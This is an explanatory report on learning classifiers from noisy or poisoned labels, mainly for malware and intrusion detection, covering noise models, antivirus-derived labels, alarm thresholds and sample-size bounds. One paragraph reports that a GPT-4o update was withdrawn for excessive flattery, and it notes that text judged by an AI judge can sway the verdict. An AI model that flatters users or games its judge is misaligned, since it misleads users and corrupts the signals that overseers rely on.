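# Learning from noisy labels in security-sensitive settings: what a learner can and cannot certify

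## What are noisy labels, and what would it mean to certify a prediction?

In supervised classification, a machine learning algorithm learns to sort objects into categories from examples whose categories are already recorded. Each example consists of features, which are measurements of the object, and a label, which is its recorded category. A malware detector, for instance, learns from files that analysts or antivirus products have judged malicious or benign, and its features might include a file's size and the system functions it calls. The algorithm, or learner, uses the examples to produce a classifier, a function that assigns a label to any new object with the same kinds of features. It picks this function from a fixed set, the hypothesis class, which might contain every straight-line boundary between two groups of points, or every function that a particular neural network can compute.

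Recorded labels are sometimes wrong. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, lists human error, ambiguity, faulty annotation pipelines and sensor failures among the causes, and adds that in security and finance people may corrupt the data on purpose. The clean label is the one an example should carry, and the observed label is the one the dataset records. A learner usually sees only the observed label. The two sometimes differ even in well-known datasets. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, estimated that 645 missile images in ImageNet, a large image collection, carry the label of the broader class "projectile". They also found several errors in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that researchers had presumed error-free.

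Suppose 10,000 files each have an observed label of malicious or benign, and 10% of those labels are wrong. A perfect detector gives every file its correct label, so it disagrees with about 1,000 of the observed labels and appears to be 90% accurate when checked against them. A detector that reproduced all 10,000 observed labels would get a perfect score on the same check but misclassify about 1,000 files.

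### The PAC guarantee

In 1984, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed the standard form of guarantee for a learned classifier, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). A classifier's clean error is the probability that it disagrees with the clean label of a new example. Under a PAC guarantee, the clean error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the training sample, where ε and δ are small numbers.

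Both numbers are necessary, as Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. The ε allows for rare cases that a sample of reasonable size will probably not contain, and the δ allows for the chance that a random sample is very unrepresentative. If ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, and many teams each train a detector on a fresh random sample of the required size, then in the long run at least 95% of them will have a detector that misjudges no more than 2% of new files. A team cannot tell from the guarantee whether its own detector meets that limit, or which files it misjudges.

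The guarantee depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, though that distribution can be anything. Servedio compares a learner outside its training distribution to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. The basic version also assumes that the true rule belongs to a class known in advance. The agnostic version drops this assumption and guarantees only that the error is at most ε above the lowest error achieved by any classifier in the hypothesis class.

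Noisy labels fit into this framework with one change. In the definition that Diochnos gives, the training examples come from a faulty source, while the criterion for success remains the clean error. The simplest faulty source flips every label independently with the same probability η, the noise rate, which must be below one half. If a classifier has clean error e, it disagrees with an observed label in two cases: it errs and the label is right, with probability (1 − η)e, or it is right and the label is wrong, with probability η(1 − e). Together these give

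disagreement rate = η + (1 − 2η)e.

The perfect detector has e = 0, so at η = 0.1 the formula gives the 10% disagreement in the example. A detector with 5% clean error disagrees with 14% of the labels, or about 1,400 files in 10,000. Since 1 − 2η is positive, a lower clean error means a lower expected disagreement, so ranking classifiers by expected disagreement with the observed labels still puts them in the right order. However, the gaps in expected disagreement are smaller than the gaps in clean error, so a learner needs more examples to recover the ranking.

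### Two things that go by the name of irreducible noise

Some error remains no matter how many examples a learner collects, and its cause is usually called irreducible noise. The term covers two different situations. In the first, a file's features determine its correct label, but someone recorded the wrong one. In the second, the features don't determine the correct label. For example, a company's technicians and intruders may use the same remote-control program, so two copies can be identical byte for byte even though one is part of a break-in. If the features describe only the file, no classifier can tell the copies apart.

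The difference shows up in the label probability p(x), the probability that an example with features x has the positive clean label (in this case, malicious). When the features settle the matter, p(x) is 0 or 1. For the remote-control program it might be 0.6. Now let random flips act on the labels. An observed label reads "malicious" if the clean label is malicious and survives, with probability (1 − η)p(x), or if the clean label is benign and flips, with probability η(1 − p(x)). The observed label probability is the sum:

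η + (1 − 2η)p(x).

At η = 0.2, this is 0.2 when p(x) = 0, 0.5 when p(x) = 0.5, and 0.8 when p(x) = 1. The flips compress the range from 0 to 1 into the range from 0.2 to 0.8. At this noise level, a file with a 0.8 probability of being labeled malicious is certain to be malicious.

Return to the 10% noise of the running example, and give the learner unlimited files, so that it knows every observed label probability exactly.

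| | Label probability p(x) | Observed label probability | Best achievable error on the clean label | Best achievable error on the next observed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File whose features settle the answer | 1 | 0.90 | 0% | 10% |
| Remote-control program | 0.6 | 0.58 | 40% | 42% |

For the first file, the observed probability is above one half, so the learner predicts "malicious" and is always right. With unlimited data, recording errors no longer affect the learned rule, but they still occur in new labels, so a correct rule will disagree with one observed label in ten. For the remote-control program, the learner also predicts "malicious", the better of two poor options, and is wrong on 40% of the copies. More data of the same kind would not reduce that error.

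Label noise and real uncertainty can look the same in the data. An observed probability of 0.9 for the label "malicious" may mean that the clean label is always "malicious" and 10% of labels are flipped, or that the clean label is "malicious" 90% of the time and no labels are flipped. The best yes-or-no answer is "malicious" in both cases, but estimating the clean label probability requires knowing the noise rate or making an assumption from which to infer it.

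### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more training examples would remove it, and aleatoric if they would not. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with weather forecasting. If a forecaster is very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, only aleatoric uncertainty remains. If the forecaster gives 20% as a best guess from limited records, much of the uncertainty is epistemic.

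Northcutt and colleagues call label noise aleatoric and reserve "epistemic" for the model's errors. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the true outcome given the features, excluding faults in the collected data, and counts everything else as epistemic. For a two-valued label that variance is p(x)(1 − p(x)), which is 0 for the file with a definite answer and 0.24 for the remote-control program. Under this definition, wrong labels for the definite file add no aleatoric uncertainty. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different targets. Recording errors are aleatoric for someone predicting the next observed label, but someone predicting the clean label can overcome them with enough data, provided the flips are random and rare enough.

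The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also moves when the features change. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the learner has one feature and separate completely when it has two. If the dataset had recorded who installed the remote-control program, the 40% error might have disappeared. But a rule over more features usually takes more data to learn, so epistemic uncertainty rises as aleatoric uncertainty falls. Variation between annotators is another borderline case. Baan and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, point out that this variation can shrink where the annotators' guidelines are part of its cause, even though it looks like a fixed property of the data. They conclude that where an uncertainty comes from and whether it can be reduced are separate questions.

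A sharper objection concerns the words "more training examples". According to the review *Machine Learning* (2025), epistemic uncertainty in machine-learning research usually means uncertainty about a trained model's parameters, which a larger training set would reduce. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which a larger training set doesn't help. There are two kinds of input, and all the training data come from the first kind, whose labels are coin flips. The label of the second kind equals a hidden bit that has no effect on the first. The learner's uncertainty about that bit is a lack of knowledge, but more data of the first kind can't reduce it, while one labelled example of the second kind would remove it.

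Young therefore splits the epistemic part in two, according to whether more data from the same source would be enough or data from a different source is needed. The second case occurs in security when, for example, a detector trained on any number of files from office computers may learn nothing about phone malware. It seems right to keep the ordinary definitions and ask each time which source the extra examples would come from.

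### What the corrupting process may do

Random flips are the mildest of several noise models. The table lists five in rough order of strength and shows how each could corrupt 10% of the running example. It assumes that half of the files are malicious and a fifth are "packed", meaning compressed or encrypted in a way that hides their contents.

| Noise model | What the corrupting process may do | One way to spoil 1,000 of the 10,000 files |
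|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Flip every label independently with the same probability, below one half | Each label flips with probability 10% |
| Class-conditional noise | Flip labels at one rate for malicious files and at another for benign files | 18% of malicious files and 2% of benign files get the wrong label |
| Massart noise | Flip each label with a probability that depends on the file's features and never exceeds a bound below one half | 30% of packed files and 5% of the others get the wrong label |
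| Adversarial flips | Inspect the sample and change chosen labels, up to a budget | An attacker relabels 1,000 files, all from one malware family |
| Arbitrary corruption | Replace chosen examples, features and label alike, up to a budget | An attacker swaps 1,000 real files for invented ones |

The order matters because a guarantee proved for one model carries over to every special case of that model, and in general to no others. Random noise is a special case of both class-conditional and Massart noise, but neither of those two is a special case of the other. As Diochnos notes, class-conditional theory typically requires only that the two flip rates add up to less than one, so one of them may exceed one half, which Massart noise forbids. Suppose that 60% of malicious files are labelled "benign" and 10% of benign files are labelled "malicious". A file that is certainly malicious then has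 a 0.4 probability of being labelled "malicious", and one that is certainly benign has a 0.1 probability. A learner can still tell them apart, but if it follows the majority of the observed labels, it will classify every malicious file as benign. Diochnos gives labels produced by an earlier, biased classifier as a realistic source of such rates.

The first three models describe accidental errors, and the last two describe an adversary. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line between "benign" and "adversarial" noise, with random flips as its standard benign case. An adversary's strength depends heavily on whether it can choose which examples to corrupt. In malicious classification noise, chance selects the labels the adversary can change, and the adversary decides only what to do with each. In nasty classification noise,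 as *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) defines it, the adversary sees the whole sample and also chooses the points. Diochnos prefers to call the nasty model a poisoning attack and to reserve "noise" for cases where chance selects the examples. To keep random errors and attacks separate, this report writes η for the rate of random errors, and β (a fraction of the training data) or r (a number of labels) for an attacker's corruption budget.

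Models of arbitrary corruption differ in the same way. Under malicious noise, examples are drawn one at a time, chance determines which ones the adversary may replace, and the adversary cannot see later examples when replacing one. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) describes nasty noise as letting the adversary inspect all the clean examples before choosing which to replace. Wherever an outsider can submit files or labels, it is safer to assume that the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt, because an attacker who wants one particular program to pass as benign has no reason to spread errors evenly.

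### Six claims that a learner might certify

A certificate is a statement that accompanies a prediction or a model and has been proved under stated assumptions. The term covers at least six kinds of statement, which concern different things.

The PAC guarantee bounds a classifier's average error over a whole population of files. For example, it might guarantee that at most 2% of new files will get the wrong answer. That may not reassure someone who owns just one of those files. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a medical test, where a patient cares how reliable her own result is, not how reliable the test is on average.

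A claim of optimality compares a classifier with the other rules in its hypothesis class. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, study learners that output a classifier together with a proof that its error is at most opt + ε, where opt is the lowest error of any rule in the class. They measure error against the observed labels, including the noisy ones. If the best rule disagrees with 25% of those labels, a rule that disagrees with 26% can have a valid certificate at ε = 0.01. The certificate shows that the learner found a rule close to the best in the class, but not whether the class contains a good rule.

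Some claims concern a single example's label probability, such as "this file is malicious with probability 0.7". Dong (2023), in *Generalized Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks*, observes that recovering such probabilities is a stricter requirement than accuracy, since a network can be right nearly always and still report full confidence where the true probability is well below 1. Calibration is a weaker property that is often confused with recovering these probabilities. It requires that about 70% of the files scored 0.7 are malicious, but the individual files' probabilities can vary widely as long as they average about 0.7. No method can remove certain limits on what a learner can certify about single examples without assuming something about how similar files relate to one another.

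A coverage guarantee applies when a learner outputs a set of candidate labels instead of a single label. It states that the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee is usually marginal, meaning it averages over all files. With α = 0.05, a method could miss the true label of every file in a malware family that makes up 4% of the traffic and still satisfy the guarantee. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast this with conditional coverage, where the guarantee holds for (almost) every possible set of features. With noisy labels, the guarantee must also specify whether "true" refers to the clean label or the observed one.

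A stability certificate proves that a learning procedure would make the same prediction for a given file under any corruption within a given budget, for example if an attacker had changed any 50 of the 10,000 labels. It does not prove that the prediction is correct. A learner that ignores its data and calls every file benign is perfectly stable, so its certificates are valid even when the file is malware.

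Correctness is the strongest of the six. It means that the prediction for this file equals its clean label, whatever an attacker did within the budget. Proving this requires an assumption that ties the data to the truth, usually that the true rule belongs to a known hypothesis class. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe a learner that keeps every rule in the class that fits all the examples and discards the rest. If the labels are clean, the true rule is among those kept, so when all the kept rules agree on a new file, their answer must be right. A single wrong label makes the learner discard the true rule, and the guarantee no longer holds. With 1,000 wrong labels among 10,000 files, a learner can prove its answers correct only if it keeps rules that contradict some of the data and abstains (declines to answer) wherever those rules disagree.

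## Where do wrong labels come from in security work, and what do mistakes cost?

The running example assumes that 10% of labels are wrong. The real figure is hard to measure because security data rarely come with reliable labels to check against. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because a detector needs labelled attacks to learn from, and labelling attacks at scale takes a detector. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls, including inaccurate or unstable labels, and found at least three of the ten in every paper.

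Data preparation can also spoil a correct label. Arp and colleagues examined a dataset of 39,757 snippets of program code, 26% of them labelled as containing a vulnerability. The researchers who trained a neural network on it had cut each snippet to 50 tokens (roughly, words and symbols) and replaced specific numbers with placeholders. The label depends on whether a piece of data fits into the memory reserved for it, and after these changes nobody can tell in some snippets. The preparation turned a definite label into an uncertain one, moving the label probability p(x) away from 0 or 1.

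### Antivirus verdicts as labels

Many malware datasets take their labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs each submitted file through about 70 antivirus engines and lists their verdicts. The engines often disagree, so researchers usually call a file malicious if at least t engines flag it. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal. Fifty of them set t = 1, and 104 relied on a single snapshot of the verdicts.

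Zhu and colleagues then had 65 engines rescan 14,423 Windows files every day for over a year. The files were all new to the service, and about half had at least one "malicious" verdict on the first day. The engines changed their verdicts about 2.6 million times, and more than half of these changes were glitches that soon reversed. When one "malicious" verdict was enough to label a file malicious (t = 1), the combined label switched between "malicious" and "benign" for 41.6% of the files. When two were required (t = 2), it switched for only 3.1%. Relying on a single day's scan is therefore much less risky with a threshold of two engines than with a threshold of one.

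But a stable label can still be wrong. To test correctness separately, Zhu and colleagues made 120 new malicious files by disguising the code of four known ransomware programs, and collected 236 benign files. Thresholds below 15 worked well on ordinary benign programs. When the benign programs also had disguised code, which is common in commercial software, many engines flagged them and no threshold worked well. The test was small and covered only ransomware, so it gives no general error rate.

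Newer datasets use the same kind of label more carefully. *EMBER2024* (2025) waits at least 90 days after a file first appears and takes the latest verdicts, although Zhu and colleagues found that waiting did little to stabilize individual engines' verdicts. *MH-1M* (2025), a collection of 1.34 million Android apps, requires four engines to agree. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) also require four, count an app as benign only if no engine flags it, and discard apps flagged by one to three engines.

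Haque and colleagues also compared the recorded verdicts for their 369,906 malicious apps with current ones. Only 2,985 (0.8%) now count as benign, but the share is 5.19% for apps from 2017. Nearly a quarter of that year's malicious apps had lost more than half of their detections. They checked only the malicious apps, so the comparison gives no estimate of how many apps labeled benign are malware. Requiring detections from ten engines instead of four would remove 58% of the malicious apps, so a stricter rule is not an easy fix either.

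In another experiment, Haque and colleagues trained detectors on malware flagged by exactly four engines, exactly five, and so on up to 13. Performance changed little, and they concluded that changes in software over time probably harm detectors more than label noise does. But the test labels came from the same engines as the training labels, so the experiment could not reveal errors that the engines share.

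*MASCOT* (2025) compared antivirus verdicts with outside evidence. Researchers compiled malware from published source code and uploaded 1,161 of the resulting programs to VirusTotal. Of these, 9.9% were not detected by any engine, although their own documentation described them as malicious. Some of that documentation may be exaggerated, and these exact files were probably new to the engines.

*AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took labels for 8,172 malicious Android apps from analysts' published reports. It compared them with the output of two tools that merge antivirus engines' verdicts into a family name. For 25.38% of the apps that both tools named, the tools agreed with each other but not with the analysts. Representative classifiers were over 96% accurate when trained on the analysts' labels, but only about 60% accurate when trained on antivirus labels and scored against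 the analysts'.

These figures concern the names of malware families, and the error rate for "malicious" versus "benign" may be much lower. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that analysts also make mistakes. But their data include samples of one family, Gigabud, that no engine flagged. The labelling rule in *LAMDA* would label those samples benign.

### Labels in network traffic

People who build datasets for detecting network intrusions often stage the attacks, so they know when each one took place, but they can still mislabel traffic when deciding which of it belongs to an attack. CICIDS2017, a widely used dataset from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, contains over 2.8 million records of network connections. Its creators labelled a connection as an attack if it ran between the attacking and victim machines during the attack's time window.

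*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) re-examined the dataset's raw traffic and found two main faults. The software that divided the traffic into connections ended many of them too early, and the leftover packets became separate records with the same label. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset. The labelling rule also marked connections as attacks when the attacker sent no data. For example, infected machines tried to contact the machine that controlled them, and the rule labelled these attempts "Bot" even though two in three were rejected.

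Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the records. Bot records fell from 1,956 to 738, and records of one kind of web attack fell from 652 to 27. Whether a rejected attempt was mislabelled depends on the task. Engelen and colleagues counted the label as an error because their detector judges each connection on its own. For someone looking for infected machines, a failed call to the controller is still useful evidence.

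### Who controls the labels

None of these errors required an adversary. To plant errors deliberately, an attacker must influence whoever or whatever produces the labels. The most direct way is through user reports. A mail service that learns from its spam button lets each user label the messages they receive, so someone with many accounts controls many labels. With crowdsourced verdicts, an attacker also has to outvote the other participants, which may take few votes if an item is obscure.

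Anyone can submit a file to VirusTotal, and Zhu and colleagues cite a report of over a million submissions a day, but the verdicts come from antivirus engines. An outsider can therefore choose which examples enter a dataset but can influence their labels only indirectly.

Copied labels make that indirect influence more powerful. Zhu and colleagues found a group of six engines, from several companies, whose daily verdicts were nearly identical on about 98% of the files. They also found engines that tended to change a verdict shortly after others had done so. These engines may be copying each other or reacting to the same outside blacklist, and either would make counting votes less reliable. If four engines each wrongly flag 5% of benign files, and their errors are independent, all four will flag about six benign files in a million. If all four instead repeat one source with that error rate,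 they will all flag the same 5% of benign files, and an attacker who misleads that source will change all four votes.

A feedback loop can produce wrong labels without any outside source of error. Suppose a company retrains its detector on last month's files and uses the detector's verdicts as labels wherever no analyst intervened. A malicious file that the detector missed then enters the training data as benign, and the next detector is more likely to pass similar files. Analysts mostly investigate alarms, so they may never see the error.

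The corruption budget r counts wrong labels, but an attacker's effort through these routes depends on how many accounts or sources they must control. One compromised source can change thousands of labels. A certificate that holds for any 50 wrong labels may protect against 50 dishonest users who each label one file, but it does not protect against a vendor that supplies 10,000 verdicts. Before relying on a budget, a team needs to know how many labels each participant can affect.

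The same question arises for labels used to train AI systems. Chatbot developers often show people two answers to the same request and record which one they prefer. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The person who compares the answers controls the label. There may be no single clean label, because careful people can disagree about which answer is better.

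Some developers replace the human judge with another AI model. That gives control over the labels to whoever builds the judge and writes its instructions, and any bias in the judge affects every comparison, much like bias in a shared source of antivirus verdicts. The judged text can also influence the verdict, so the system that wrote the text has some control over how it is labeled.

Ordinary users can also have this control. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of release because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The users were not attacking the model, but the case shows that their ratings could help change a widely used system.

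### Rare attacks and false alarms

The cost of a wrong label depends on the decision that follows, and most files that a detector checks are harmless. Suppose that 1 file in 1,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 99% of malicious files and raises a false alarm on 1% of benign ones. Among 100,000 files, 100 are malicious and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 99,900 are benign, and 1% of them cause 999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

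99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 0.09.

When one case in 1,000 is malicious, only about 9% of the alarms are real. Arp and colleagues give an example with the same detection rates but one malicious case for every 100 benign ones, where about half of the alarms are real. The detector is equally good in both cases, but false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when malware is rarer. To make half of the alarms real at 1 in 1,000, the detector would have to cut its false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%.

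Rarity also magnifies the effect of errors in the training labels. If 20% of the labels on these 100,000 files flip at random, 80 malicious files keep the label "malicious" and 19,980 benign files gain it. Only 0.4% of the files labelled "malicious" are then actually malicious.

### When should a detector raise an alarm?

A low share of real alarms doesn't make a detector useless. An analyst may need ten minutes to dismiss a false alarm, while a missed attack may shut down a company. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If a file is malicious with probability p, an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and silence has an expected cost of pM. The alarm is cheaper when (1 − p)F < pM, which means

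p > F / (F + M).

If both errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5, and the detector should choose the more likely label. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. A flagged file has a 9% chance of being malicious, well above this threshold, so the alarm is worthwhile even though it is probably false. The table compares three policies for the 100,000 files, with the harm of a false alarm set at 1.

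| Policy | Malicious files missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alarm | 100 | 0 | 99.9% | 9,900 |
| Use the detector | 1 | 999 | 99.0% | 1,098 |
| Raise an alarm on every file | 0 | 99,900 | 0.1% | 99,900 |

The policy with the fewest errors does not have the lowest cost. Never raising an alarm produces a tenth as many errors as using the detector but costs nine times as much.

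The threshold applies to the probability that the clean label is "malicious". A learner that ignores label noise instead estimates the probability that the observed label is "malicious", which is η + (1 − 2η)p(x). At η = 0.2 this is never below 0.2, or 20 times the threshold, so every file triggers an alarm, even one that is certainly benign. Flagging every file is the most expensive policy in the table, and the learner ends up with it even if it estimates the observed probabilities perfectly.

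The same failure occurs at any noise rate η above 1%, because the observed probability can't fall below η and every file therefore exceeds a threshold of 0.01. A threshold of 0.5 doesn't have this problem, because the observed probability exceeds 0.5 exactly when p(x) does. Random flips can therefore leave the best yes-or-no prediction unchanged and still lead to bad decisions when one kind of error does much more harm than the other.

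A team that knows the noise rate can correct the threshold. At η = 0.2, a clean probability of 0.01 corresponds to an observed probability of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.206. The learner must then distinguish 0.206 from the 0.2 of a harmless file, so a small error in η has a large effect. If the team believes η is 0.19, it will set the threshold at 0.1962 and again raise an alarm on every file. If it believes η is 0.21, it will set the threshold at 0.2158 and ignore files with up to a 2.6% chance of being malicious.

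The direction of the errors matters too. Benign files labelled "malicious" create the floor that makes the threshold fail. Malicious files labelled "benign" are a mild problem when the errors are spread evenly. If a random 10% of malicious files are mislabelled this way and there are no other errors, the observed probability is 0.9p(x) and the right threshold moves only from 0.01 to 0.009. But if the errors all fall on one family, as with the Gigabud samples that no engine flagged, the learner may estimate that family's probability as zero.

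Training sets with an artificial mix of files can produce the opposite failure. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and benign apps and ended with about 37% malware. Suppose half of the training files are malicious, but only 1 file in 1,000 is malicious in deployment. The team correctly adjusts the learner's scores for this difference by dividing the odds by 999. If 20% of the training labels were flipped at random, a file that is certainly malicious scores 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. After the adjustment, its estimated probability is about 0.004, below the threshold of 0.01, so no file triggers an alarm.

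### Why average accuracy is too weak a guarantee

A PAC guarantee limits only the total share of errors. If 1 file in 1,000 is malicious, a detector that never raises an alarm has a clean error of 0.001, so it satisfies any guarantee with ε of 0.001 or more. For the total error alone to guarantee that a detector misses at most 1% of malicious files, ε would have to be 0.00001. A detector that misses 1% of malicious files and raises false alarms on 1% of benign ones has a total error of 0.01, which is 1,000 times higher. Separate limits on misses and false alarms would describe this detector much better.

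A classifier can have high overall accuracy but do poorly on one class of traffic. Engelen and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the original and corrected versions of the CICIDS2017 data. Its overall accuracy was 0.99 on both, but its recall on Bot traffic, the share of that traffic it recognised, was 0.45 on the original and 0.99 on the corrected version. The test labels changed along with the training labels, so part of the improvement may come from fairer scoring.

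Arp and colleagues got a similar result without changing any labels. They trained an Android malware classifier on benign apps from Google Play and malicious apps from Chinese app stores, then repeated the test with both kinds from Google Play. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, but recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, which means the number of malicious apps missed per 1,000 rose from 36 to 154. The first classifier had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from.

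An attacker can also change the mix of files that the average depends on. If a detector's errors fall mostly on one unusual kind of program, an attacker who discovers this can send only programs of that kind, and the detector may then be wrong about every malicious file it receives. The defender therefore needs a limit on the errors for that kind of program, or a claim about the particular file.

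## How much data does it take to see through random label errors?

When every training label is correct, a learner can look for a rule that fits all of them. Suppose it chooses among N hypotheses, one of which is the true rule. Call a hypothesis bad if its clean error is at least ε. A bad hypothesis agrees with a random example with probability at most 1 − ε, so it agrees with all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most exp(−εm). With (1/ε) ln(N/δ) examples, the chance that any bad hypothesis fits them all is at most δ. For example, a detector with four adjustable thresholds, each with 100 possible settings, gives N = 100⁴ = 10⁸. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 461 examples are enough.

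At a noise rate of 10%, about 46 of the 461 labels are wrong, so the true rule no longer fits them all, and probably no other hypothesis does either. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) studied the natural fix of choosing the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest labels. They proved that this works at any noise rate below one half and calculated how many examples are enough.

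### The Angluin–Laird bound

By the earlier formula, a hypothesis with clean error e is expected to disagree with a fraction η + e(1 − 2η) of the noisy labels. This fraction is η for the true rule and at least η + ε(1 − 2η) for a bad hypothesis, so noise shrinks the gap between them from ε to ε(1 − 2η). With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, the true rule disagrees with 10% of the labels on average, and a bad hypothesis with at least 14%. At η = 0.4, the figures are 40% and at least 41%.

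The learner sees only a sample, so it measures these rates with some error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m independent outcomes, each 0 or 1, differs from its expected value by ξ or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2mξ²). Let ξ be half the gap, or ε(1 − 2η)/2. If every measured rate is less than ξ from its expected value, the true rule's rate is below the midpoint of the gap and every bad hypothesis's rate is above it, so the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements can't be a bad one.

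Putting this ξ into the inequality shows that a given hypothesis strays too far with probability at most 2 exp(−mε²(1 − 2η)²/2). There are N hypotheses, so the probability that at least one strays is at most N times as large. Requiring that product to be no more than δ, and solving for m, gives

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

For N = 10⁸ and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is 23.72. At η = 0.1 the learner needs 47.44 / (0.0025 × 0.64), or 29,649 examples. At η = 0.4 it needs 47.44 / (0.0025 × 0.04), or 474,380. The learner needs sixteen times as many examples at η = 0.4 because the gap is a quarter as wide and the requirement grows with the inverse square of the gap. The number of hypotheses matters much less, since multiplying it by 1,000 would add only 8,635 examples at η = 0.1.

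The learner uses η only to decide how many examples to collect, not to choose a hypothesis, so an upper bound on the noise rate is enough, though a loose bound means collecting more data than necessary. If the assumed bound is below the true rate, the certificate is invalid. For example, a team might assume η = 0.1, collect 29,649 examples and announce a clean error below 5%. If the true noise rate is 0.4, the same calculation supports only a clean error below 20%.

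The proof relies on counting hypotheses, so it applies only to finite classes. For infinite classes, such as all linear classifiers, the VC dimension replaces ln N, along with some logarithmic factors. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Angluin and Laird report that the classes learnable from a finite sample are those with finite VC dimension, with or without random label noise.

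### Comparing each hypothesis with the truth

At η = 0, where the labels are clean, the Angluin–Laird bound is 18,976 examples, although 461 are enough. Most of the increase from 461 to 29,649 therefore comes from the method of proof. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each disagreement rate separately, but only files that two hypotheses classify differently can help tell them apart. On any other file, both hypotheses agree with the label or both disagree with it, whether the label is right or wrong.

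Take a hypothesis with clean error e and compare it with the true rule. They differ on a fraction e of the files. On such a file, the observed label supports the true rule with probability 1 − η and the other hypothesis with probability η. The wrong hypothesis can win only if at least half of these labels are wrong. A standard calculation (a Chernoff bound) puts the probability of that at no more than exp(−me(√(1 − η) − √η)²). Adding this up over all bad hypotheses shows that

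m ≥ ln(N/δ) / (ε(√(1 − η) − √η)²)

examples are enough. The table compares the two requirements for N = 10⁸, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

| Noise rate η | Angluin–Laird bound | Direct comparison with the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18,976 | 461 |
| 0.1 | 29,649 | 1,152 |
| 0.4 | 474,380 | 22,794 |

The sample size from the direct comparison grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², and at η = 0 it equals the clean-label figure. Angluin and Laird credit a bound of this kind to Laird's 1987 dissertation. The dependence on noise remains, because (√(1 − η) − √η)² is always between (1 − 2η)²/2 and (1 − 2η)².

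No algorithm can avoid that dependence. A label carries at most 0.53 bits of information about the clean label if it is wrong 10% of the time, and at most 0.03 bits if it is wrong 40% of the time. In the 1990s, Simon proved a lower bound proportional to V / (ε(1 − 2η)²), where V is the VC dimension, and Aslam and Decatur proved one proportional to ln(1/δ) / (ε(1 − 2η)²). *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples* (Gentile and Helmbold, 1998) compares the information a learner needs with the information each example supplies. For several common classes, including linear classifiers, it raises Simon's bound by a factor of log(1/ε) when the noise rate is bounded away from zero. This result holds even if the learner knows the noise rate and the distribution of the features.

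### Enough data, but too many rules to search

These figures hold only if the learner can find the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest labels, which may take far too long. Consider rules of the form "malicious if the file has all of these features". With 30 yes-or-no features there are 2³⁰ such rules, about a billion, and each extra feature doubles the number. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the best rule for an arbitrary sample is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. They started from a problem known to be hard, choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link touches a chosen point, and encoded it as labelled examples whose best rule gives the solution.

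However, a learner can have a low clean error without finding that rule. Angluin and Laird gave a fast algorithm that tests the features one at a time. For each feature, it measures what fraction of the files without that feature are labeled malicious. If the true rule requires the feature, all of these files are benign, so the fraction is only η. If the rule doesn't require it and half of these files are malicious, the fraction is one half. The learner keeps the features whose fraction is close to η, so it makes 30 checks instead of searching through a billion rules. A feature that almost every file has is hard to test this way, but including it or leaving it out changes few predictions.

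Fast algorithms may need more data than slow ones. Wang, Zarifis and their co-authors studied linear classifiers under random label flips, with every example at least a distance γ from the boundary. About 1/(γ²ε) examples are enough in principle, but their fast algorithm uses about 1/(γ²ε²). They also proved lower bounds for two broad families of algorithms, which suggest that any fast method needs the larger amount. At ε = 0.05, the larger amount is about 20 times the smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms.

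### Correcting the loss

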